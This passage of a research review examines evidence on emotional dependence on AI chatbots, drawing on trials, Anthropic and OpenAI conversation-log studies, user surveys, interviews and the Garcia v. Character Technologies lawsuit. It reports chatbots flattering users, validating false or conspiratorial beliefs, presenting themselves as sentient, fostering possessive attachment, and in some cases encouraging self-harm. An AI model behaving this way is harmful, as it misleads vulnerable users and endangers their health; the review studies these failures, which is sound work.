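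The review shows that the evidence is thin, but it doesn't rule out addiction. The records of its original search were lost, and it doesn't claim to include every relevant study. A separate review, *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026), reached a similar judgement about quality, rating 16 of 22 studies with original data as weaker evidence and six as moderate. It also notes that researchers use words such as "attachment", "reliance" and "dependence" for different processes.

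Others think the comparison with addiction is useful. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* points out that chatbots, like other things people use compulsively, are always available and respond at once, and that they carry little risk of rejection. De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", according to the Harvard research institute D3. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

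Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia studied 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared that they might be. Neuroscience News reports that some couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, or neglected work, studies and relationships. The stricter definition requires harms of this kind. But the researchers selected posts about addiction, so we can't tell from them how common addiction is. Some posts also came from people caught in endless rounds of questions and answers, which have little to do with companionship. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) says that the chatbots' design could be partly to blame.

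Distress at losing an AI is especially hard to interpret. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens users' anger and grief after Replika removed erotic roleplay to withdrawal, but does not call it a diagnosable condition. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that such distress may be a normal response to losing a source of support. A widower whose companion app closes might be upset for the same reason he would be if a friend moved away.

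Researchers can look for withdrawal by observing people who stop using AI. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people's mood did not clearly change when they gave up AI for two weeks, but few of them had relied on it for emotional support.

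## Records of real conversations

AI companies have records of conversations that people started on their own, rather than at a researcher's request as in a trial. These records include conversations with heavy users and people in crisis, whom trials tend to miss.

### How companies study chats without reading them

Companies store far more conversations than their staff could read, and many users would object to staff reading them, so companies have a language model read them instead. They give the model a conversation and a question, such as whether the AI called the user by a pet name, and count the yes answers. Researchers call a model used this way a *classifier*. Staff see only the totals and sometimes a summary of a group of similar conversations, with personal details left out.

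Suppose the woman tells Claude about the missed birthday dinner and finishes with "thanks, that helps". A classifier can detect that her last message is more cheerful than her first, but the conversation doesn't show whether she still felt better the next morning, whether she rang her sister, or whether she thought the advice was wrong but didn't say so. Beliefs are especially hard to track because a log shows them only if she types them, and a change is visible only if she states her belief both before and after it.

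Classifiers also measure rare things poorly. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) had an unhealthy attachment to an AI, a classifier that catches 90% of them would flag 1,350 people. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, that would add 9,985 more. In total, it would flag 1.1% of users, over seven times the true share, and almost nine in ten of the people flagged would have no such attachment.

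### Support and companionship on Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. Claude classified 2.9% of them as affective, meaning that the user wanted help with an emotional or psychological need, such as coaching, counselling or relationship advice. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay, which Anthropic trains Claude to discourage, made up less than 0.1%.

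These figures are shares of conversations, while the surveys measure the share of people who use AI for support, which can be much larger. Someone who asks Claude about spreadsheets fifty times and about her sister once has used it for support, but only one of her 51 conversations is affective. People use Claude mostly for work, so the share of affective conversations may be higher on other chatbots.

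In supportive conversations, users' wording became slightly more positive. Anthropic used a classifier to rate the wording and compared users' first three messages with their last three, in conversations where they sent at least six. The most common result was no change, but more conversations became positive than became negative. *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) gives the classifier's instructions, which were to rate only how a feeling is expressed and ignore the subject, so "I feel such peace thinking about death" counts as positive.

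Some of the improvement could come from the way people tell a story. As Anthropic acknowledges, they tend to begin with what hurt and use more neutral language once they have explained it. They might do the same in a diary. The trials in which people rated their own mood before and after a chat are better evidence that conversations help. Wording is also weak evidence of how people interpret what happened to them. The woman might sound calmer at the end because she now doubts that her sister meant any harm, or because she has decided never to speak to her again.

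Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone wanted dangerous weight-loss advice. Anthropic notes that a listener who almost never objects could entrench the user's existing views. However, the classifier counted both refusing a request and disputing a claim as pushback, so we can't tell from this result how often Claude questioned someone's interpretation of their situation, or how often it should have.

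### Flattery by topic

Anthropic measured flattery directly a year later in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, leaving about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of the requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

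A classifier judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under challenge, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Because relationships came up much more often than spirituality, they accounted for the largest share of sycophantic conversations, about a third. In some of these, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or helped a user interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest.

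Anthropic's 9% figure depends heavily on the definition. Klem and Peters found a far higher rate in the Claude app, but they tested it on Reddit quarrels, which are harder cases, and also counted validation and hedging, which Anthropic's classifier did not target. Ordinary users probably encounter a rate closer to Anthropic's, while the Reddit figure is closer to what happens when the user is in the wrong.

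Anthropic attributes the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pressure from users. People challenged Claude's replies in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other topics, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with a challenge and 9% of those without. But these challenges can explain very little of the gap between topics. If a challenge adds 9 percentage points to the chance of sycophancy, six more challenges per hundred conversations add only about half a point, while the rate for relationships is 16 points above the average. Hearing only one side of a story, which Anthropic also mentions, seems a likelier cause, because a user's description of her sister leaves more room for bias than her bank balance does.

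To reduce this flattery, Anthropic trained Claude on artificial relationship conversations in which the user criticises Claude's first assessment or floods it with one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic then tested its newer models on real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. The new model had to continue the conversation as if it had written the flattering replies, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved on other topics. The two models differ in many ways, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement.

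Anthropic also says transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. A lower rate of flattery improves the replies, but it may or may not have made users any less sure of themselves.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab researchers who ran the 28-day trial also studied ordinary ChatGPT users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for speaking aloud. It compared a random group of users with "power users", who were among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

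The researchers built 25 classifiers. Five broad ones tested for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, poor self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. If one of these flagged a conversation, narrower classifiers checked it for details such as pet names or expressions of affection. This saves a great deal of computing, but the narrower classifiers are never run on emotional conversations that the broad ones miss.

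Emotional use was concentrated in a small minority. Even among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most triggered a typical classifier for emotional content in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few in more than half of their conversations. Over the study period, the emotional content of most people's conversations stayed level or declined, while a small group's increased. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in these users' lives had caused the increase.

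The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a short survey. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to. Among the roughly 400 respondents whose conversations were also classified, those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection and sought more support in their chats, so the classifiers seem to detect something that users recognise in themselves. But the survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey missed many of the voice users it was meant to reach.

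In a separate sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most classifiers responded three to ten times as often to spoken conversations as to typed ones. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose to speak, so this difference doesn't show that speaking makes people more emotional. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in the 28-day trial, they found no clear evidence that those who spoke were more emotional.

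OpenAI later estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Its definition of worrying use includes exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Platformer pointed out that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

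The true number could be well above or below that. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and it expects its estimates to change as its methods improve. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point would be more than 900,000 people. The figure also counts one week at a time, so it could describe the same million people every week or a much larger number who each go through a difficult period.

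OpenAI also said an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. It defined "undesirable" itself, with advice from clinicians. When clinicians rated replies in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

### Conversations that could distort beliefs

Anthropic's 2025 study left out delusions and conspiracy theories. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The team used Claude to rate how far each conversation could lead someone to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements, or act against their own values. They also used it to check for signs that this had already happened, such as the person acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude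 had written.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's view of right and wrong | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves decisions in many areas of life to the AI | 0.018% |

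Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs about reality in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. When they included moderate cases of all three kinds, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for those about software.

Claude's most common error in these conversations was agreeing too readily with what the user already believed. It seldom invented falsehoods. The beliefs at risk were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, such as "my sister doesn't care about me." In most conversations that could distort the user's beliefs about reality, the problem grew as the user built on each agreeable reply. This is compatible with the earlier finding that users' wording usually becomes a little more cheerful, since someone can be pleased to hear that her suspicions are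 correct.

The 0.048% amounts to about 720 conversations. In one group, users thanked Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy, or acted on the belief by confronting people or ending relationships. Most went on believing it. This is closer to evidence of changed beliefs than anything in the other company studies, but some of these users may have been convinced before the chat.

Sharma and colleagues regard their rates of actual distortion as minimums, because people who act on a false belief or come to regret a message often don't return to tell Claude. False alarms, however, could make the rates too high. The team found that Claude's severity ratings were within one level of people's ratings over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a rating of "moderate" as agreeing with one of "severe".

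In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had higher approval than average across topics. Approval was also above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements. These signs often included regret.

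A company can't rely on ratings to warn it about false beliefs, because people who hold them are satisfied. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward when it trained the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict which replies people will prefer. They gave it 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't make this behaviour much more or less common.

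In the rated conversations, potential distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, which may have contributed. But users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The logs aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

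In conversations where Claude found moderate or severe reliance on the AI, about a quarter of users appeared to have no working support from other people, and most of the rest had partial support. These users might depend on Claude because they have no one else, or they might have let other relationships lapse as they came to rely on it. A single conversation rarely shows which came first.

### Logs from people who were harmed

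Researchers outside the companies have to ask users for their logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Moore, Anthis and colleagues, uses logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm in connection with a chatbot. Some answered the researchers' own survey, and others shared their logs through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

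Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and listed 28 things to look for, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot dismissing evidence against one. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score, from 0 to 10, how well each description fitted every message, given the three messages before it. For most items, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

To check the results, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves and agreed with Gemini on 77.9% of them. They also calculated kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.57 between Gemini and the majority of the human raters, and 0.61 among the humans, so the model did almost as well as a person on an ambiguous task. But reliability varied, and Gemini's kappa was only 0.08 for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, so that count is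 very unreliable.

The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Moore and colleagues also report that most chatbot messages were sycophantic, over 70% in one place and over 80% in another. Both figures probably overstate the flattery, because they include messages that only restated what the user had said, as a good listener might.

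In these cases, people did come to believe things that weren't true. One user began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one log the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a friendly AI only slightly changed participants' belief that AI is conscious. Some users in the logs had exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

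It is harder to tell how much of this the chatbots caused. Moore and colleagues estimated that after a user declared romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to declare its own within three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have invited affection and stayed longer. The pattern resembles the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated, but some of these users might have developed delusions without a chatbot.

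The chatbots also responded erratically in emergencies. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. In response, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time.

These percentages don't measure how common such spirals are. All 19 people came forward because they had been harmed. Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no sign of delusion and had none from contented users, so it is unclear how often chatbots call ordinary people's ideas historic. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure doesn't measure how common the spirals are either, because it includes people who would have been ill anyway.

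### Who controls the records

AI companies have an interest in what these studies find, because a low rate of dependence reassures customers and regulators, while a high one could help someone suing the company. The companies also choose what to count, write the classifiers and decide what to publish. In Anthropic's studies, Claude graded its own conversations. According to the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI's own team analyzed the ChatGPT logs. The New York Times reports that OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment before that project.

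Still, some of the results are unwelcome to the companies that published them. Anthropic disclosed that Claude flattered users in a quarter of conversations about relationships, and that users approved of conversations that might mislead them. Sharma et al. and Phang et al. released their classifier instructions, so other researchers can apply them to other logs. But outsiders can't run them on the same conversations to check the rates, or find out whether a company has kept a study private.

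Independent researchers aren't free of ties to AI companies either. Moore and colleagues received computing credits from OpenAI and Google and a gift from OpenAI, although their paper is unflattering to the industry. They want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with researchers and health authorities through secure archives. Researchers could use the borderline cases to compare people who became deluded with people who had similar conversations and did not.

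Even complete logs would not show what people do or think after they close the app. Anthropic has proposed interviewing users after they receive guidance from Claude. If it asked them how sure they were of their beliefs before and after the conversation, it could find out whether those beliefs had changed, at least among people willing to be interviewed by the company that makes the AI.

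## Surveys, follow-up studies and interviews with companion users

Researchers who survey companion users can ask whether they have friends and how lonely they were before they opened the app, which chat logs rarely show. In several surveys, people who turn to AI for company were lonelier or less happy than other people. Lonely people may seek out AI, AI may make them lonelier, or both.

### Who feels worse

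For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Participants rated six statements about their lives, such as "I feel lonely", from 1 to 7, and the average was their well-being score. Of the participants, 237 also donated chat logs, containing 464,687 messages in total.

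Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51.0% described their favourite one with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of the donated conversations, and romantic roleplay in 68.0%. Some of this was probably fiction, since users playing a character may ask for comfort they don't need themselves.

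People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points (roughly 0.36 standard deviations) lower on well-being than people who used them equally intensively for other reasons. Well-being was more strongly related to the number of friends and relatives a person could confide in. In an analysis that included these close ties but not intensity of use, people who used the chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.22 points lower, while people with one standard deviation more close ties scored about half a point higher.

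Across the whole sample, people who used the chatbots more intensively were happier, perhaps partly because the intensity questionnaire asked whether they were proud of using them. Among people who used them mainly for companionship, though, well-being was about the same however intensively they used them. The gap in well-being between companionship users and other users was therefore widest among heavy users, but only because the other users were happier the more intensively they used the chatbots.

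Willingness to confide showed a different pattern. Among people who used the chatbots mainly for companionship, those one standard deviation more willing to share personal matters scored about 0.3 points lower on well-being. Among everyone else, they scored slightly higher. In the donated logs, conversations where people disclosed a lot were often about emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state would have low well-being whatever they told a chatbot, so confiding may be a sign of distress rather than a cause.

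The evidence for both patterns depends on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main purpose. Neither pattern was clear when Zhang and colleagues instead used people's descriptions of their chatbots to identify companionship.

People with fewer close ties were slightly more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, and more willing to confide in them. The link between having few ties and low well-being was about as strong among people who used the chatbots for company as among those who didn't, so companionship neither made up for a lack of friends nor made it worse.

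Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reported that users with few offline ties "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't show how they felt before and after. The article also linked intensive use to poor well-being among people with few ties, but the published results show the opposite association. Among people with few close ties, one standard deviation more intensive use was associated with about 0.36 points higher well-being, compared with 0.14 points among people with many.

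Zhang and colleagues think those figures suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends. The figures fit equally well with the idea that isolated people get more out of chatbots. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study that supports the second idea. In that study, companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people.

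### The same users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered a follow-up survey about twelve months later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using the chatbots.

People who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later. They also used them more for companionship and confided in them more, even after the researchers accounted for their original purpose. Of the 331 people who continued, 173 described a chatbot as some kind of companion at the start and 217 did a year later. This supports Shi and colleagues' argument that people can come to treat a chatbot as a companion without looking for one.

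Almost 63% of the original participants did not return, mainly because they had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used the chatbots less intensively. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second figure covers only the people who came back, so it doesn't show that users became less satisfied.

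To correct for drop-out, the researchers used a method devised by the economist James Heckman. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from their answers in the first survey and their history on Prolific. They then converted that chance into a number, λ:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here z is the point on the standard bell curve where the area to its left, Φ(z), equals the person's chance of returning, and φ(z) is the curve's height there. λ is 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance of returning and 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance.

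A person who returns despite a high λ was predicted to drop out, so she probably has some trait that the survey didn't measure, such as unusual conscientiousness. If that trait also affects well-being, it will distort a comparison among the people who returned. Including λ in the analysis is meant to remove that distortion.

The method works best if the researchers know something that affects whether people return but has no other connection with their well-being. This study used the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. The correction would be less reliable if people who do a lot of paid surveys also tend to spend more time alone.

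The follow-up tested the idea that companions lower well-being by taking the place of human contact. The researchers estimated two links, measured in standard deviations:

- People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person.
- People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher, after accounting for their well-being a year earlier.

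Multiplying the two gives the effect through reduced human contact, which is tiny, at about −0.02 standard deviations. The researchers conclude that reduced contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, because the remaining link was no longer statistically clear. But the remaining link was −0.06, so reduced contact accounts for only about a quarter of the total.

The timing is also a problem, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey and so don't know whether it had fallen. Chatbot use at the start did not clearly predict well-being a year later, except through its link with use at the follow-up. To test whether the timing mattered, the researchers simulated use between the two surveys by blending use at the start with use at the follow-up. The link with well-being weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start.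 So people who were unhappy at the follow-up were using the chatbots more then, but there is little sign that earlier use had made them unhappy.

### Which comes first?

More frequent surveys can show more about the order of events. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed 2,149 adults for a year. The participants lived in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and 979 of them completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Each survey asked how often participants had used chatbots socially over the past four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey period.

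The researchers measured loneliness in two ways, with different results.

| Measure of loneliness | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | Not clearly |

The evidence that lonely people turn to AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI makes them lonelier. Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which she wouldn't expect chatbot use to change. On this view, chatbot use may affect how isolated people feel without changing how connected they believe they are. But Folk and Dunn urge caution. The analysis was exploratory, and when researchers test several relationships, some can look real by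 chance.

Repeated surveys improve on a single one because researchers can account for how lonely each person was at the start. If lonely people use chatbots more but the chatbots don't affect loneliness, use should not predict a further rise in loneliness after this adjustment. With enough surveys, researchers can also compare each person's answers at different times, which removes the influence of lasting differences between people, such as shyness.

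Follow-up studies still can't rule out causes that change between surveys. Suppose a man retires in January. By April he misses his colleagues and has started talking to ChatGPT. By August the colleagues have stopped calling, and he is lonelier. His chatbot use rose before his loneliness deepened, but retirement caused both. Folk and Dunn asked about several major events, including moving house, breakups and becoming a parent, and found that these did not predict more chatbot use. A list of major events would miss gradual changes, though, such as a friendship that fades over a year.

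The interval between surveys also affects what they can detect. If a conversation makes someone feel less alone for an evening, a question about the past four months will probably miss it. One year may be too short to detect whether AI use displaces friends over several years.

Another approach is to match companion users with similar non-users and compare how the two groups change. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that did this with Reddit posts. Companion users came to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also expressed more grief and wrote more about other people. Matching only balances what the researchers can see, and they can't tell from a post whether someone's partner has just moved out. People may also write more openly about distress after practising with an AI, even if they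 feel no worse.

The French trial gives better evidence that daily personal conversations with AI can increase loneliness, because it assigned people at random. Lonely people may well seek out AI and then become slightly lonelier because of it, but the surveys can't show how much each effect contributes to the link between AI use and loneliness.

### Depression and everyday AI use

A much larger survey found a similar link with depression. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 20,847 people in spring 2025. About 10% used AI every day, and 32.0% of these daily users had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else.

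People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points (about 0.16 standard deviations) higher on a 27-point depression scale than people who never used it, after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics. Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher, so symptoms did not keep rising with use. Social media use did not explain the link, which was clear among people aged 25 to 64 but not among those aged 18 to 24, the group that usually causes the most concern.

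The survey asked about AI use in general, not companionship. Personal use was associated with slightly more depressive symptoms, while use for work or school was not, but personal use could include anything from planning a holiday to discussing a divorce. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with AI use worsening depression, depression increasing AI use, or neither.

*Beyond Frequency* surveyed Chinese university students about what they used AI for and found no link between overall use and depressive symptoms. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, but this link was weaker than the links for writing assistance and programming. Getting help with an essay seems unlikely to cause depression, so students who are struggling may simply use AI more for several purposes, including company.

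### Users who say it helps

Some of the people closest to an AI companion are also the least lonely. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of them with general assistants such as ChatGPT. They used a statistical method to sort people into five groups with similar answers about their relationship with the AI, including how enriching and useful it was and how much they felt it was part of themselves. The table lists the groups from least to most close, with all scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

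| Group | Share of users | Belief that the AI can feel | Sense of connection | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as an object | 8.3% | 1.13 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged | 27.2% | 1.69 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral | 22.2% | 3.43 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Close but casual | 35.9% | 3.36 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Closely bonded | 6.5% | 3.94 | 6.00 | 2.63 |

The sense of connection rose steadily with closeness, and group membership accounted for 34% of the differences between people. But participants rated how talking to the AI affected their feelings of closeness and care, so those fond of their AI could be expected to give high ratings. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as humanlike also said it had improved their social lives, but their answers about their social lives did not show an improvement.

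Loneliness is a better test because the questions were not about the AI. The closely bonded group was clearly less lonely than the neutral group and the group that treated the AI as an object, but group membership explained only 4% of the differences in loneliness, and the closely bonded group had only about 30 people. A close bond with an AI might relieve loneliness, or people who form close bonds easily might also have more friends. Some of those who treated the AI as an object may have been lonely, tried it for company and been disappointed.

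Even the closely bonded users in the survey did not quite agree, on average, that their AI could feel, so strong attachment evidently doesn't require that belief. By contrast, in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people who had suffered harm, every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. The closely bonded users in the survey also found their AI the most useful of any group, so for them it was both a friend and a tool.

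Diaries record people's feelings closer to the time they use AI. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) recruited people who used AI for emotional support at least weekly. The 24 who finished the study wrote 92 diary entries over two weeks and then gave interviews. Of these participants, 22 described going from difficult feelings, such as anxiety about exams, to better ones, such as relief or motivation. They filled in each entry after the conversation, so they were recalling how they had felt before it. One found it helpful simply "to type it all out", and writing in a paper diary might have helped in the same way.

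Several also reported benefits beyond a better mood. One used a method the AI had suggested for talking to a partner and said the situation improved. Others valued hearing different perspectives or organizing their thoughts. These accounts suggest that some people reconsidered their problems, although the researchers did not measure any particular belief before and after.

Half of the participants worried about flattery, addiction or isolation. One, whom the researchers call Owen, suspected that an AI might sometimes comfort or encourage users only because the company would lose customers if the AI kept opposing them. Support is hard to judge by how welcome it is, because sound advice and flattery can both bring relief.

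Most participants thought they could manage the risk. Volpato and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 felt in control of the conversation, and many said they judged the answers for themselves. But 17 had learned to shape the AI's replies, and some trusted it more as a result. One of them, Leigh, liked it because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". Users could shape replies this way to get more disagreement or to remove any that remained.

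For some, use had become a habit. Leigh said that after six months, picking up the phone and starting a conversation "kind of happens automatically". That could be an early sign of wanting the conversations without much liking them, or it could be no more worrying than a nightly phone call to a friend. The study excluded people taking medication for their mental health, so it can't show how such conversations affect many of those at greatest risk.

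### Young adults in love with an AI

The benefits and risks both seem larger in romantic relationships. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romance with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. Ten were still in the relationship. The AI partners ran on companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and on general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

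Participants said the relationships had improved their well-being, eased symptoms of mental health disorders and taught them social skills. For some, the AI complemented formal treatment. Some also came to expect more of future partners and felt confident enough to wait for someone who would treat them well. That is a change in belief about oneself, possibly a good one for someone who has put up with bad treatment.

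Higher expectations can also become unrealistic, because human partners get tired and have needs of their own, while an AI is available at any hour and requires little in return. Some participants lost interest in dating people, and some compared their relationship with the AI to a drug they couldn't quit. When relationships ended, it was often because the AI had lost its continuity or had come to seem inadequate, and many people later returned or came to see the relationship differently.

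Four of the 16 participants made remarks suggesting that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly through online communities devoted to AI companions, where such ideas may be more common, and they had no record of what participants believed before the romance began. The interviews show that attachment and unusual beliefs about AI can occur together, but not how often they do or which leads to the other.

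An AI can also encourage people to talk to one another. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the others used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. They rated the real conversation no differently, so the AI's excessive positivity did not seem to spoil it. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to begin. The woman whose sister missed her birthday dinner might get more from an AI that helps her write the first sentence of a phone call than from one she talks to every night.

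## Deaths, lawsuits and law

Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of children who had confided in chatbots. Unlike surveys or company logs, these lawsuits can combine months of one person's conversations with what relatives saw at home. But each side picks the evidence that helps it, and a complaint is only the family's account.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

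The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises her allegations. Sewell mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and left his school's basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters, and that they both became very depressed when apart. If the allegations are accurate, his case fits the definition of emotional dependence better than anything the trials measured, because separation distressed him while the rest of his life was getting worse.

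In one exchange, Sewell told the character that the world was cruel and that he was "meaningless" in it. It answered affectionately, did not question that belief, and asked him to stay faithful and ignore romantic interest from others. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, accuses AI companies of designing chatbots to mirror and validate children's emotions and to come between children and other people. Garcia also said that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human who could help. The exchanges the court quotes contain more affection and possessiveness than agreement, so they are better evidence about relationship-seeking behaviour than about flattery.

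The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred her claims, and that Character.AI was not a "product" under product liability law. Google also argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the judge did not rule on what caused Sewell's death.

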